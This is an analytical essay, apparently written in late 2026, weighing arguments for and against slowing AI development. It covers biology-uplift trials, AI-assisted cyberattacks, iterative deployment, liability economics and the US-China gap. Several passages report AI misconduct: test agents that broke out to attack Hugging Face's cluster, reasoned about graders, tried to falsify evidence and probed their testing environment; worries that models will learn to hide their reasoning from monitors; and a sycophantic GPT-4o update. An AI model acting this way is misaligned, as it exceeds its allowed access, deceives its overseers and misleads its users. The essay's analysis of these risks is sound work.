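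Models may also be dangerous in some fields and mediocre in others. Thompson and his co-author point out that a model can practice coding millions of times within days, since a computer can run the program and reward the model if it works. Feedback in laboratory biology is much slower because a person has to handle the materials and wait for cells to grow.

The best experiment on this subject suggests that AI gave beginners little help in 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and gave them laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the central sequence of tasks. About 5 percent of the AI group (four people) did so,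 compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group (five people).

This null result is reassuring, but less than it first appears. Only nine people finished, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although the differences could be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants were also beginners, so the trial can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

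The models they used are now more than a year old. Bill Gates believes that AI crossed a dangerous threshold in biology and hacking early in 2026, according to La Tercera's *La gran discusión sobre la IA*. He can point to real hacking attacks, but nobody has yet published a biology trial of this kind with 2026 models, so neither his warning about biology nor a sceptic's reassurance has been directly tested.

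### Will defenses contain the harm?

The most developed case against alarm is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to be about as transformative as electricity but to spread about as slowly, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and changing how people work are separate steps with their own delays. They also expect organizations to keep important decisions from an AI system until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. They argue that a system that pursued its orders in absurd or harmful ways would fail those early trials.

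Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to drastic measures designed for a superintelligence, because they think such measures could make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. They describe their forecast that AI will be a normal technology as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

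The July attack is awkward for the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that concerns trust. The agents took control of a research cluster without anyone at OpenAI deciding that they were reliable enough to have it. They did so during a test, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover bad behavior safely. Their strongest reply would be that the test did expose the behavior, that Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and that OpenAI has since tightened its controls.

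Their argument about delay is also stronger for benefits than for harm. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks stand between AI's capabilities and its effects, good or bad, "especially" for anyone trying to get something useful out of it. A hospital that adopts AI has to train staff, protect patients' records and satisfy regulators, but a criminal gang doesn't, so it may put a new model to use within days.

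Narayanan and Kapoor answered this kind of objection in May 2026, in a reply to a writer who accepted their account of the economy but thought that the dangers in hacking and biology justified restricting what companies may release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the costs of such intervention and ways to build resilience without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience. This is a serious concession, because defenses can't contain these dangers without funding.

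After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a much longer essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They look for a middle ground between security specialists and the AI safety researchers who see an alignment crisis. They take the incidents seriously and list several less familiar ones, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate and others that attacked a public software repository.

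Their disagreement with Amodei is narrower than it looks, because much of it is about whether AI research by AI will produce a sudden change or run into the same delays as everything else. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity arrives, and he gave recursive self-improvement as his example. Amodei thinks a partial form of recursive self-improvement has begun. Someone could therefore accept the whole framework today and still drop it next year if a discontinuity arrived.

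People who reject the framework don't have to favor a slower pace, either. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that people can control AI without a technical breakthrough, and argues that AI can differ from past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. Yet its author thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because the United States must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks.

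### The security specialists and the attacks of October

Many professional network defenders dislike how AI leaders talk about hacking. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them in September for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne takes the summer's incidents seriously but complains of "cybersecurity being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He sees a gap in the reasoning from "AI can hack" to "AI can control everything" and from there to "AI will kill us all".

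Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the most specific criticism. He called Amodei's forecast of a botnet taking over the internet "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break into so many machines, how the botnet would survive there or how it would escape the police. The criticism is fair, because Amodei gave a date but not the mechanism that would help defenders prepare.

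Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, rejected Coxon's claim that a model could avoid being unplugged by copying itself to thousands of other computers. The strongest models need specialized machines that exist almost only in data centers, so Tait sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models escaping and running elsewhere. He is probably right about ordinary computers. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet while still running on the machines OpenAI was using for them, and OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. Weaker models also don't need to escape if anyone can already download them.

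A few weeks after these interviews, security companies saw a surge of attacks that many in the industry blame on AI tools. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* covers a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported a sharp rise in October, often between 30 and 100 percent.

| Firm | What it reported for October 2026 |
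|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers for incident response teams |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72 percent on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60 percent on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27 percent on a year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases up by around two-thirds |
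| Rapid7 | Up 41 percent on a year earlier, but severe incidents level |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23 percent |
| Huntress | Incidents flat |

Some firms in the survey counted requests for help and others counted breaches, so their figures don't measure the same thing. A victim turned away by one busy firm may call others and be counted several times. Sygnia's chief executive said his company rejected as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June. Every firm surveyed also stands to gain from customers' fear. But a firm whose staff are fully occupied can't take on many more cases, so its count could stay flat even if attacks rose.

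Rapid7's result is the best evidence that the risks are overstated. Its vice-president Christiaan Beek said that lower-level break-ins had soared while severe ones held steady, and he was wary of the idea that AI was overwhelming defenders. If this pattern held everywhere, AI would mainly be making minor crime easier. It probably doesn't, because some firms reported more critical cases and hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month.

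The NCSC's findings explain how so many attacks could succeed. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's conclusion that attackers used no new weaknesses and gained no new capability from their tools. But they could now attack more quickly and persistently at low cost, using open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that the attackers' software began as a legitimate tool for testing a company's defenses. It looks for faults such as default passwords and badly configured systems. One monitoring firm found 10,848 services running such tools.

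Both sides can use this finding. The security specialists are right that familiar precautions would have stopped many of the attacks, and the NCSC mostly recommends such precautions. But organizations had decades to take them and often didn't, because a vulnerability does little harm until someone exploits it. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said that people had tolerated these vulnerabilities for far too long and that attackers could now exploit them at a previously unimaginable pace, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. Defenses will contain the harm only if people install them faster than they have so far.

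The findings also complicate the case for slowing frontier AI development. Attackers who use cheap open models don't need the newest system from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a limit on frontier training would have done little to stop them in October. Such a limit might delay stronger open models, since their makers often learn from the leading companies, but better passwords would help more for the next year or so.

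### Is it ordinary engineering?

When Huang calls AI safety "an engineering problem", he accepts that the problem exists and expects technical work to solve it. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this view. After the attack, the company built a test to measure how readily a model breaks into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which OpenAI hadn't used in July. The company also hadn't been running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

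Outside specialists draw a similar conclusion. Matt Hartman, a former American cybersecurity official whom Johnson interviewed, wants companies to monitor what agents do and restrict what they can access. He considers the resulting loss of speed a familiar trade-off. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames how people managed the system. AISI's experience fits this, since nobody was monitoring its agents in real time, though it has now begun to introduce such monitoring.

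OpenAI's numbers warrant caution. The company improved its monitors by tuning them to behavior that had just occurred, so they may do worse against something new. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when many agents share what they learn. As a rough illustration, it would have left 7 attackers instead of 700, but single agents made several of the discoveries that the rest relied on.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Its researchers found that attempts to probe the testing environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training unintentionally reinforced this behavior, which engineers later had to prevent.

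The comparison with other engineering becomes strained here, because a bridge doesn't behave differently when someone inspects it. OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about who or what would grade them and tried to falsify the evidence. Many safety researchers also fear that future models will learn to reason covertly, which would make the monitors that read their reasoning much less useful. None of this proves that engineers will fail, but their usual method of testing a product until it passes depends on the tests being good evidence of how the product will behave in use.

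Even if Huang is right, how fast to deploy AI remains an open question. Engineers often delay a launch until they have solved a problem, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack for the same reason. Huang's separate argument for releasing systems is that use and competition will speed up the repairs.

### What past false alarms prove

Sceptics can point to warnings about AI that did not come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and AI has caused no catastrophe in the four years since. It is unclear how much this record should reassure anyone.

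Suppose someone can't decide between two views. On one, AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and on the other, 0.1 percent. The chance of four quiet years is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66% on the first view and 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% on the second.

The quiet years so far were the most likely result under both the lower and the higher risk estimates, and only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower one. Someone who began with even odds should therefore now favor the lower estimate by about 60 to 40, which is a small shift. At this rate, it would take about 22 quiet years to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher.

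Smaller risks are even harder to tell apart. If the yearly risk is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent, four quiet years move even odds only to about 51 to 49 in favor of the lower figure. Yet a 1 percent yearly risk would add up to nearly 10 percent over a decade, which most people would find alarming.

The calculation probably favours the sceptics too much, because it assumes the danger was the same every year. The chatbots of 2023 could hardly act in the world, so almost everyone should have expected a quiet 2023. If only the last of the four years really tested the higher estimate, the odds move to about 53 to 47. A near miss like the July attack would also cancel out the evidence from all four quiet years if it was just one and a half times as likely in the more dangerous world. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the attack was this kind of evidence. In *The Hugging Face attack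 surprised me*, she calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

False alarms count against the people who raised them if they made a definite prediction. A forecaster who expected GPT-2 to cause serious harm in 2019 deserves less trust, and Amodei will too if nothing like the botnet he described has appeared by September 2027. The same standard applies to people who said AI agents would never attack anyone without human direction.

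### What experts estimate, and why they differ

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that it was "not unreasonable" to see a 10 percent chance of AI destroying society within a decade. La Tercera traces that estimate to Coxon and Evan Hubinger, another researcher who had left Anthropic. By contrast, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from science fiction. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan doesn't rule it out but ranks it alongside an alien invasion.

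Surveys give less extreme figures, though the best-known ones predate the agents of 2026. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers about the long-run effects of AI. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent.

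Part of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things. One is the risk that AI destroys society within a decade, and the other is the superforecasters' estimate of the risk that it kills everyone by the end of the century. But adjusting for time makes the disagreement look larger. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while the superforecasters' estimate is roughly 0.005 percent a year, or about 200 times less.

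The other reasons for the gap are harder to remove. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so each forecaster has to choose a comparison. Someone who compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species will start with a much higher estimate than someone who compares it with electricity, whose estimate will start close to zero. Forecasters also differ in how much they expect companies and governments to do about the danger before it arrives. The people who answer may also not be typical, since researchers who think AI is harmless are less likely to spend a career on its risks, and those who think it is deadly might not want to build it.

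Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in a July 2024 essay (listed in their *At a glance*) that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. In its subtitle, they accuse forecasters of laundering speculation "through pseudo-quantification". They are right that a figure like 5 percent suggests more knowledge than anyone has. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act, and its decision will make sense only if the risk lies on one side of some threshold. A year's delay often breaks even if it reduces the risk by well below 1 percentage point, so rejecting every published estimate is not enough to dismiss the danger.

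The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical of the risks, spend weeks examining one another's arguments to see whether discussion would narrow their disagreement. Afterwards the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or well-being, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Most of the sceptics thought AI could do harm but expected people to have far more time to deal with it.

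## Can companies make AI safe by releasing it and correcting faults?

Some AI executives regard release as a way to make AI safe. Altman argues that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory, and that holding back development while computing power keeps growing would lead to a larger and more dangerous jump later. Zuckerberg and Huang argue that customers and existing law already punish companies that sell unsafe products, so governments don't need new rules.

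Each argument depends on different conditions. Learning from use works if people notice faults early and the damage stays limited. For customers and courts to punish a developer, victims must also be able to identify who caused the harm, and the developer must bear the cost. The argument about computing power holds only if hardware keeps accumulating whether or not anyone trains larger models.

### What developers learn from use

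OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in 2023, sets out the policy of iterative deployment, under which OpenAI would release increasingly powerful systems and learn from each. Altman did not want people to have only "one shot to get it right" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than people. He thought gradual release would also give the public time to adapt and governments time to regulate. He noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without practical experience was very difficult.

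Release can expose rare faults that laboratory testing misses. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A company that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, about 500 will encounter it, and some will complain. Automated tests can cover far more conversations, but only of the kinds that someone thought to include.

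Learning this way exposes those 500 people to the fault before the developer corrects it. That is acceptable if the model gives them a bad recipe, but not if it helps one of them build a weapon. The lessons also have to carry over to the next model. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI came to believe they would, because it began to expect steady improvement instead of a sudden breakthrough to AGI. Experience with the old model helps less if the new one has a new kind of fault.

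Altman has supported rules alongside iterative deployment. In the 2023 essay, he called for independent audits before release and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if releases began to empower malicious actors or accelerate an unsafe race. OpenAI's more recent statement, *Built for broad benefit*, calls for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed. At Dreamforce, Altman said that some accidents are unavoidable in any industry and that he cares most about a culture of reporting and learning from them. *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) reports that he also said developers should slow down or stop if they can't keep safety ahead of capability.

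### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented success of this method is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

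In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

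Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion, and it chose to launch because the trial users were happy. The rest took about a week:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI begins releasing the update and finishes the next day.
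- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, the company sees that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: Altman announces that all free users have the old version back and that paying users will follow, in a post that Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces.
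- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes its detailed account and promises to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch.

Conditions for correcting this fault were unusually favorable. The fault was easy to see. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model endorsed even delusions and destructive ideas. Everyone knew OpenAI was responsible, and because the company ran the model on its own servers, it could replace the model for all users within a day. OpenAI also shared what it had learned. The software developer Simon Willison had criticized the company's first explanation as thin, but his *2nd May 2025* (2025) compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

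The damage may not have been small for everyone, though. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* responds to a *New York Times* article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", and OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many users acted on bad advice.

The episode is also evidence against relying on customers to keep AI safe. Users helped cause the fault, because the model learned from their thumbs-up ratings. Trial users then liked the result, which helped hide the problem. OpenAI's own experts came closest to catching it before launch. Customers did complain within days, but this was an extreme case, and they might be happy with a slightly flattering model for years.

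### Faults that appear before there are customers

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's most recent example of learning from use. OpenAI had trained a model to keep working on a hard problem for a long time, which gives it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. The company concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

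That is a fair conclusion, but a small number of employees found the faults without the public's involvement, and OpenAI could end their access to the model at any time. This supports trying a model on real work before releasing it and weakens the argument that only a public release can reveal what tests miss.

Internal use can still harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. Zuckerberg's mechanism did not apply to the unreleased research model involved, because no customer had a subscription to cancel. Customers could have left ChatGPT in response, but only after learning about the attack, and much of what they learned came from OpenAI. Customer pressure is therefore weakest when a company is working with its newest and least understood systems.

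### Would holding back cause a bigger jump later?

A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use to train larger models but haven't yet. If every developer stopped training for two years while chip factories kept running, they could use all the new chips at once when training resumed. The next models might be far more capable than the last, and developers would have no intermediate models to learn from. Altman used this argument in his 2023 essay, reproduced in the AI Alignment Forum post *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave less of an overhang.

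The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. Most of this growth came from spending more and training for longer, since the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by only about 30 percent a year. If only chips improved during a two-year pause, a developer with the same budget could then use about 1.7 times as much computing power as before. If spending also kept growing at its previous rate, the developer could use about 20 times as much.

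Companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips that fast, because they buy them to make money from new models. After ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's annual data-center revenue rose from $15 billion to $47.5 billion in one year. Release therefore helped create the computing power that, according to the overhang argument, would have arrived anyway. Altman also undercut the argument. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production, which would make any overhang larger.

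A commenter on the Alignment Forum post objected in 2023 that ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race between developers. The commenter accepted that an early arrival might make coordination easier, but only if the companies were really trying to coordinate. The commenter also suspected that Altman had adopted the argument to justify something he already wanted to do.

Nobody has observed the jump, because the industry has never paused as a whole. Anthropic's smaller experiments will recover some of the time lost to its training delay, which is some indirect evidence that progress can catch up. During a pause in training, companies would also still accumulate some chips, because those they buy to serve customers could later be used for training.

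Even a large overhang wouldn't require developers to move at full speed. Governments could end a pause gradually, or developers could limit the computing power they use. Altman suggests in his essay that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows. The overhang also isn't a reason to release models. A company that trains steadily but keeps its models private leaves no chips idle, though the public could still face a sudden jump in capability when the company releases them.

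### What customers and courts can punish

Zuckerberg argues that a company has to align its models to compete. "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote in a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

Releasing AI and correcting its faults works well when the customer suffers from the fault. If an agent keeps booking the wrong flights, its owner will cancel the subscription and the developer will lose money. The approach fails when the harm falls on people outside the transaction, which economists call an externality. A criminal who uses an agent to rob a hospital, for example, has no reason to cancel the subscription.

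Tech Policy Press' *When an AI manifesto runs into reality* makes this objection to Zuckerberg's idea that an agent should share its user's goals and values instead of the company's, since some users value bullying and harassment. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that he wrote that no technology can align with "everyone's opposing interests and values at once". He relies instead on a balance of power between people. That might protect the hospital if its own agents are good enough, but it is a different argument from saying that customers will reward safe products.

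Courts are supposed to address externalities by making those who cause harm pay for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, says companies "face significant liability if their models cause harm" (Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*). Existing law has some force here. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

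However, American product liability law has gaps that matter for AI. It applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, so someone harmed by a model that its developer uses only internally would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. It generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. A victim also has to know whom to sue, which is difficult when a hacker uses an altered open-weight model.

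Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) mentions the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 as a warning, and the case shows that the company at fault may bear little of the cost. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security firm, crashed computers around the world and disrupted thousands of flights. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said that the contract limited the security firm's liability to less than $10 million. CrowdStrike later reported that it had kept about 97 percent of its subscription revenue from existing customers.

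Meta's experience is a better example of how liability works. In the weeks before Zuckerberg's post, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle American states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* notes that Meta did not admit wrongdoing. No company would ignore a bill that large. But the settlement came nearly three years after dozens of states sued, and Meta's profit in 2024 was more than three times as large.

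### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". If a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, the company has no financial reason to care about the excess.

Suppose a company is worth *A* and has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. A precaution that costs *C* would remove the risk completely. Society gains from the precaution if

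*C* < *p* × *H*,

but the company gains only if

*C* < *p* × min(*H*, *A*),

because it can never pay more than *A*. Now let the company be worth $1 trillion, with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $10 billion. It will therefore decline a $30 billion precaution, even though the precaution would save society $70 billion more than it costs.

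| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm at 1% | What a $1 trillion company expects to pay | Share of the harm it has reason to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $3 trillion | $30 billion | $10 billion | 33% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

The harms in the table are invented, but the company's size is realistic, since investors recently valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion. The calculation also makes liability look more effective than it would be, because it assumes that victims always sue and win, and that the company keeps its full value while they do. Much of an AI company's value comes from the future profits investors expect, and that value could disappear as soon as the disaster happened.

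Huang's position is therefore much stronger for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. If a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes, liability can in principle give it the right incentive without officials deciding how it should build its models.

### Can insurance or reputation fill the gap?

Insurance could help, because an insurer can pay claims that would bankrupt the developer, though no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Insurers would also charge careless developers more, if they could tell how careful each developer was. But a company has little reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay, so a government would probably have to make insurance compulsory. That would require a new law of the kind Huang says is unnecessary. Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several had asked American regulators for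 permission to exclude it from their policies.

Reputation is a more promising reply because it can make smaller failures expensive. It can't raise the most a company can lose in a catastrophe, since lost sales and legal damages both reduce the value of the same $1 trillion company. But suppose the company also has a 10 percent chance of an embarrassing incident that would cost it $200 billion in lost business, and the same precaution would prevent it. That adds $20 billion to the company's expected loss, which brings the total to $30 billion and makes the precaution just worth buying.

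The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using the courts in a similar way. He wants them to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a small accident could easily have been an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for some of that risk while it still had the money.

Both approaches depend on other people learning about the smaller failures. Supporters of rapid release are right that millions of users will notice and publicize a fault that a company might have kept quiet, as the complaints about GPT-4o showed. But a developer may be the only one to know about a near miss during internal use. According to Huamani, OpenAI's proposals in September included clear rules for reporting incidents. Such rules would make reputation a stronger deterrent.

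### The faults of regulators

Market failures don't show that regulators would do better. It isn't obvious that a regulator would have stopped the flattering update, since even OpenAI had no test for the fault. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang warns against restricting AI because of scenarios that haven't happened, and suggests that some companies want rules "to their advantage". He also told policymakers to consult more than one or two chief executives. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson shares some of Huang's suspicion. The Standard quotes him as saying that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations.

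Making companies pay for all the harm they cause could also hold back useful products, because innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, by Nordhaus's estimate. A model might bring the public $100 billion in benefits and cause $10 billion in expected harm. If its developer earned $2 billion and had to pay the full $10 billion, it wouldn't release the model, and society would lose $90 billion in net benefits. This is a strong argument against raising damages across the board, but a weaker one against precautions aimed at the largest disasters, where the harm may far exceed the product's value.

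Huang hasn't always thought existing law was enough. Early in 2023 he said at an event in Stockholm that legal norms for using AI "have to be developed", and Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia chief urges laws, standards for safe AI* reports that he called for new laws and engineering standards. Later that year NVIDIA told Congress that AI products were already subject to existing laws. These statements are compatible, because a product can be subject to laws that don't cover everything it might do. Huang may since have decided that the remaining gaps are unimportant, but AI agents have also become far more capable of harming people who never bought them.

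Even Meta's executives don't rely entirely on customers and courts. Asianet Newsable reports that Wang wants external evaluators and independent oversight of the safety criteria for launching a model. How much this adds to safety depends on whether the overseers could block a launch that Meta's customers wanted.

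## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Because American regulators can't block AI launches in China, some accelerationists conclude that restraint at home would only change which country builds the most powerful AI. Huang made a similar argument to House committees on 1 December. In his statement, reproduced in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he called winning the AI competition "imperative" for national security, prosperity and democratic values, and said the country must not give up leadership in AI infrastructure as it had in 5G telecommunications. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports a similar argument from Trump, who says the United States is ahead and must not lose its lead because whoever wins AI wins.

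Amodei accepts part of this argument. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". But he thinks this lead makes a slower pace possible. In thezvi's summary, Amodei believes America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The blogger also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer isn't obvious, because he has two other reasons for rejecting a pause.

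Rivalry with China is a reason for full speed only if several other things are true:

- The gap is so small that a modest delay would close it.
- A short lead brings a lasting advantage.
- China is racing toward the same goal.
- China would not slow down if America did.
- American speed does not also speed up China.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch measures from public release, so ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often delay releasing their strongest models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses scores on dozens of tests to estimate the gap at six and a half months.

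Other estimates are narrower in scope. Epoch's estimate of four months compares open-weight models with closed ones, not countries, although Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking tasks. Amodei's range is closer to a maximum than an average, since he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to the Associated Press.

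The table's last column shows how much of each lead a six-week delay would use up if every American developer took part and China kept going at full speed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Share used by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch) | Open-weight against closed models | 35% |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI) | Hacking tasks | 20–35% |
| 6.5 months (80,000 Hours) | Scores on dozens of tests | 21% |
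| 7 months (Epoch) | Chinese against American models, by public release | 20% |
| 9 months (ChinaTalk) | The same, allowing for unreleased models | 15% |
| 6 to 12 months (Amodei) | The most that American companies are usually ahead | 12–23% |

Even on the shortest estimate of the lead, a six-week delay would leave about two thirds of it. Anthropic's own delay shortens the American lead by less than the table suggests, because it binds only one company and other American developers are close behind or level with it. Huang described a much smaller gap in November 2025, after he had failed to win permission to sell Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China, saying that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI", as Combs (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*. He was obviously exaggerating, and setting a policy on delay requires an estimate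 of the gap in months.

### How much of China's speed is American?

Chinese developers would probably be much further behind if they had nobody to follow. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. They can buy training data for less a few months after American companies have paid full price, read about methods that work, or steal secrets. They also use distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

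The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them 13 months ahead. IFP thinks that distillation recovers about half of that. Its figures imply a simple rule. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the ratio *R* between American and Chinese computing power is worth a quarter of 13 months:

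lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂ *R*.

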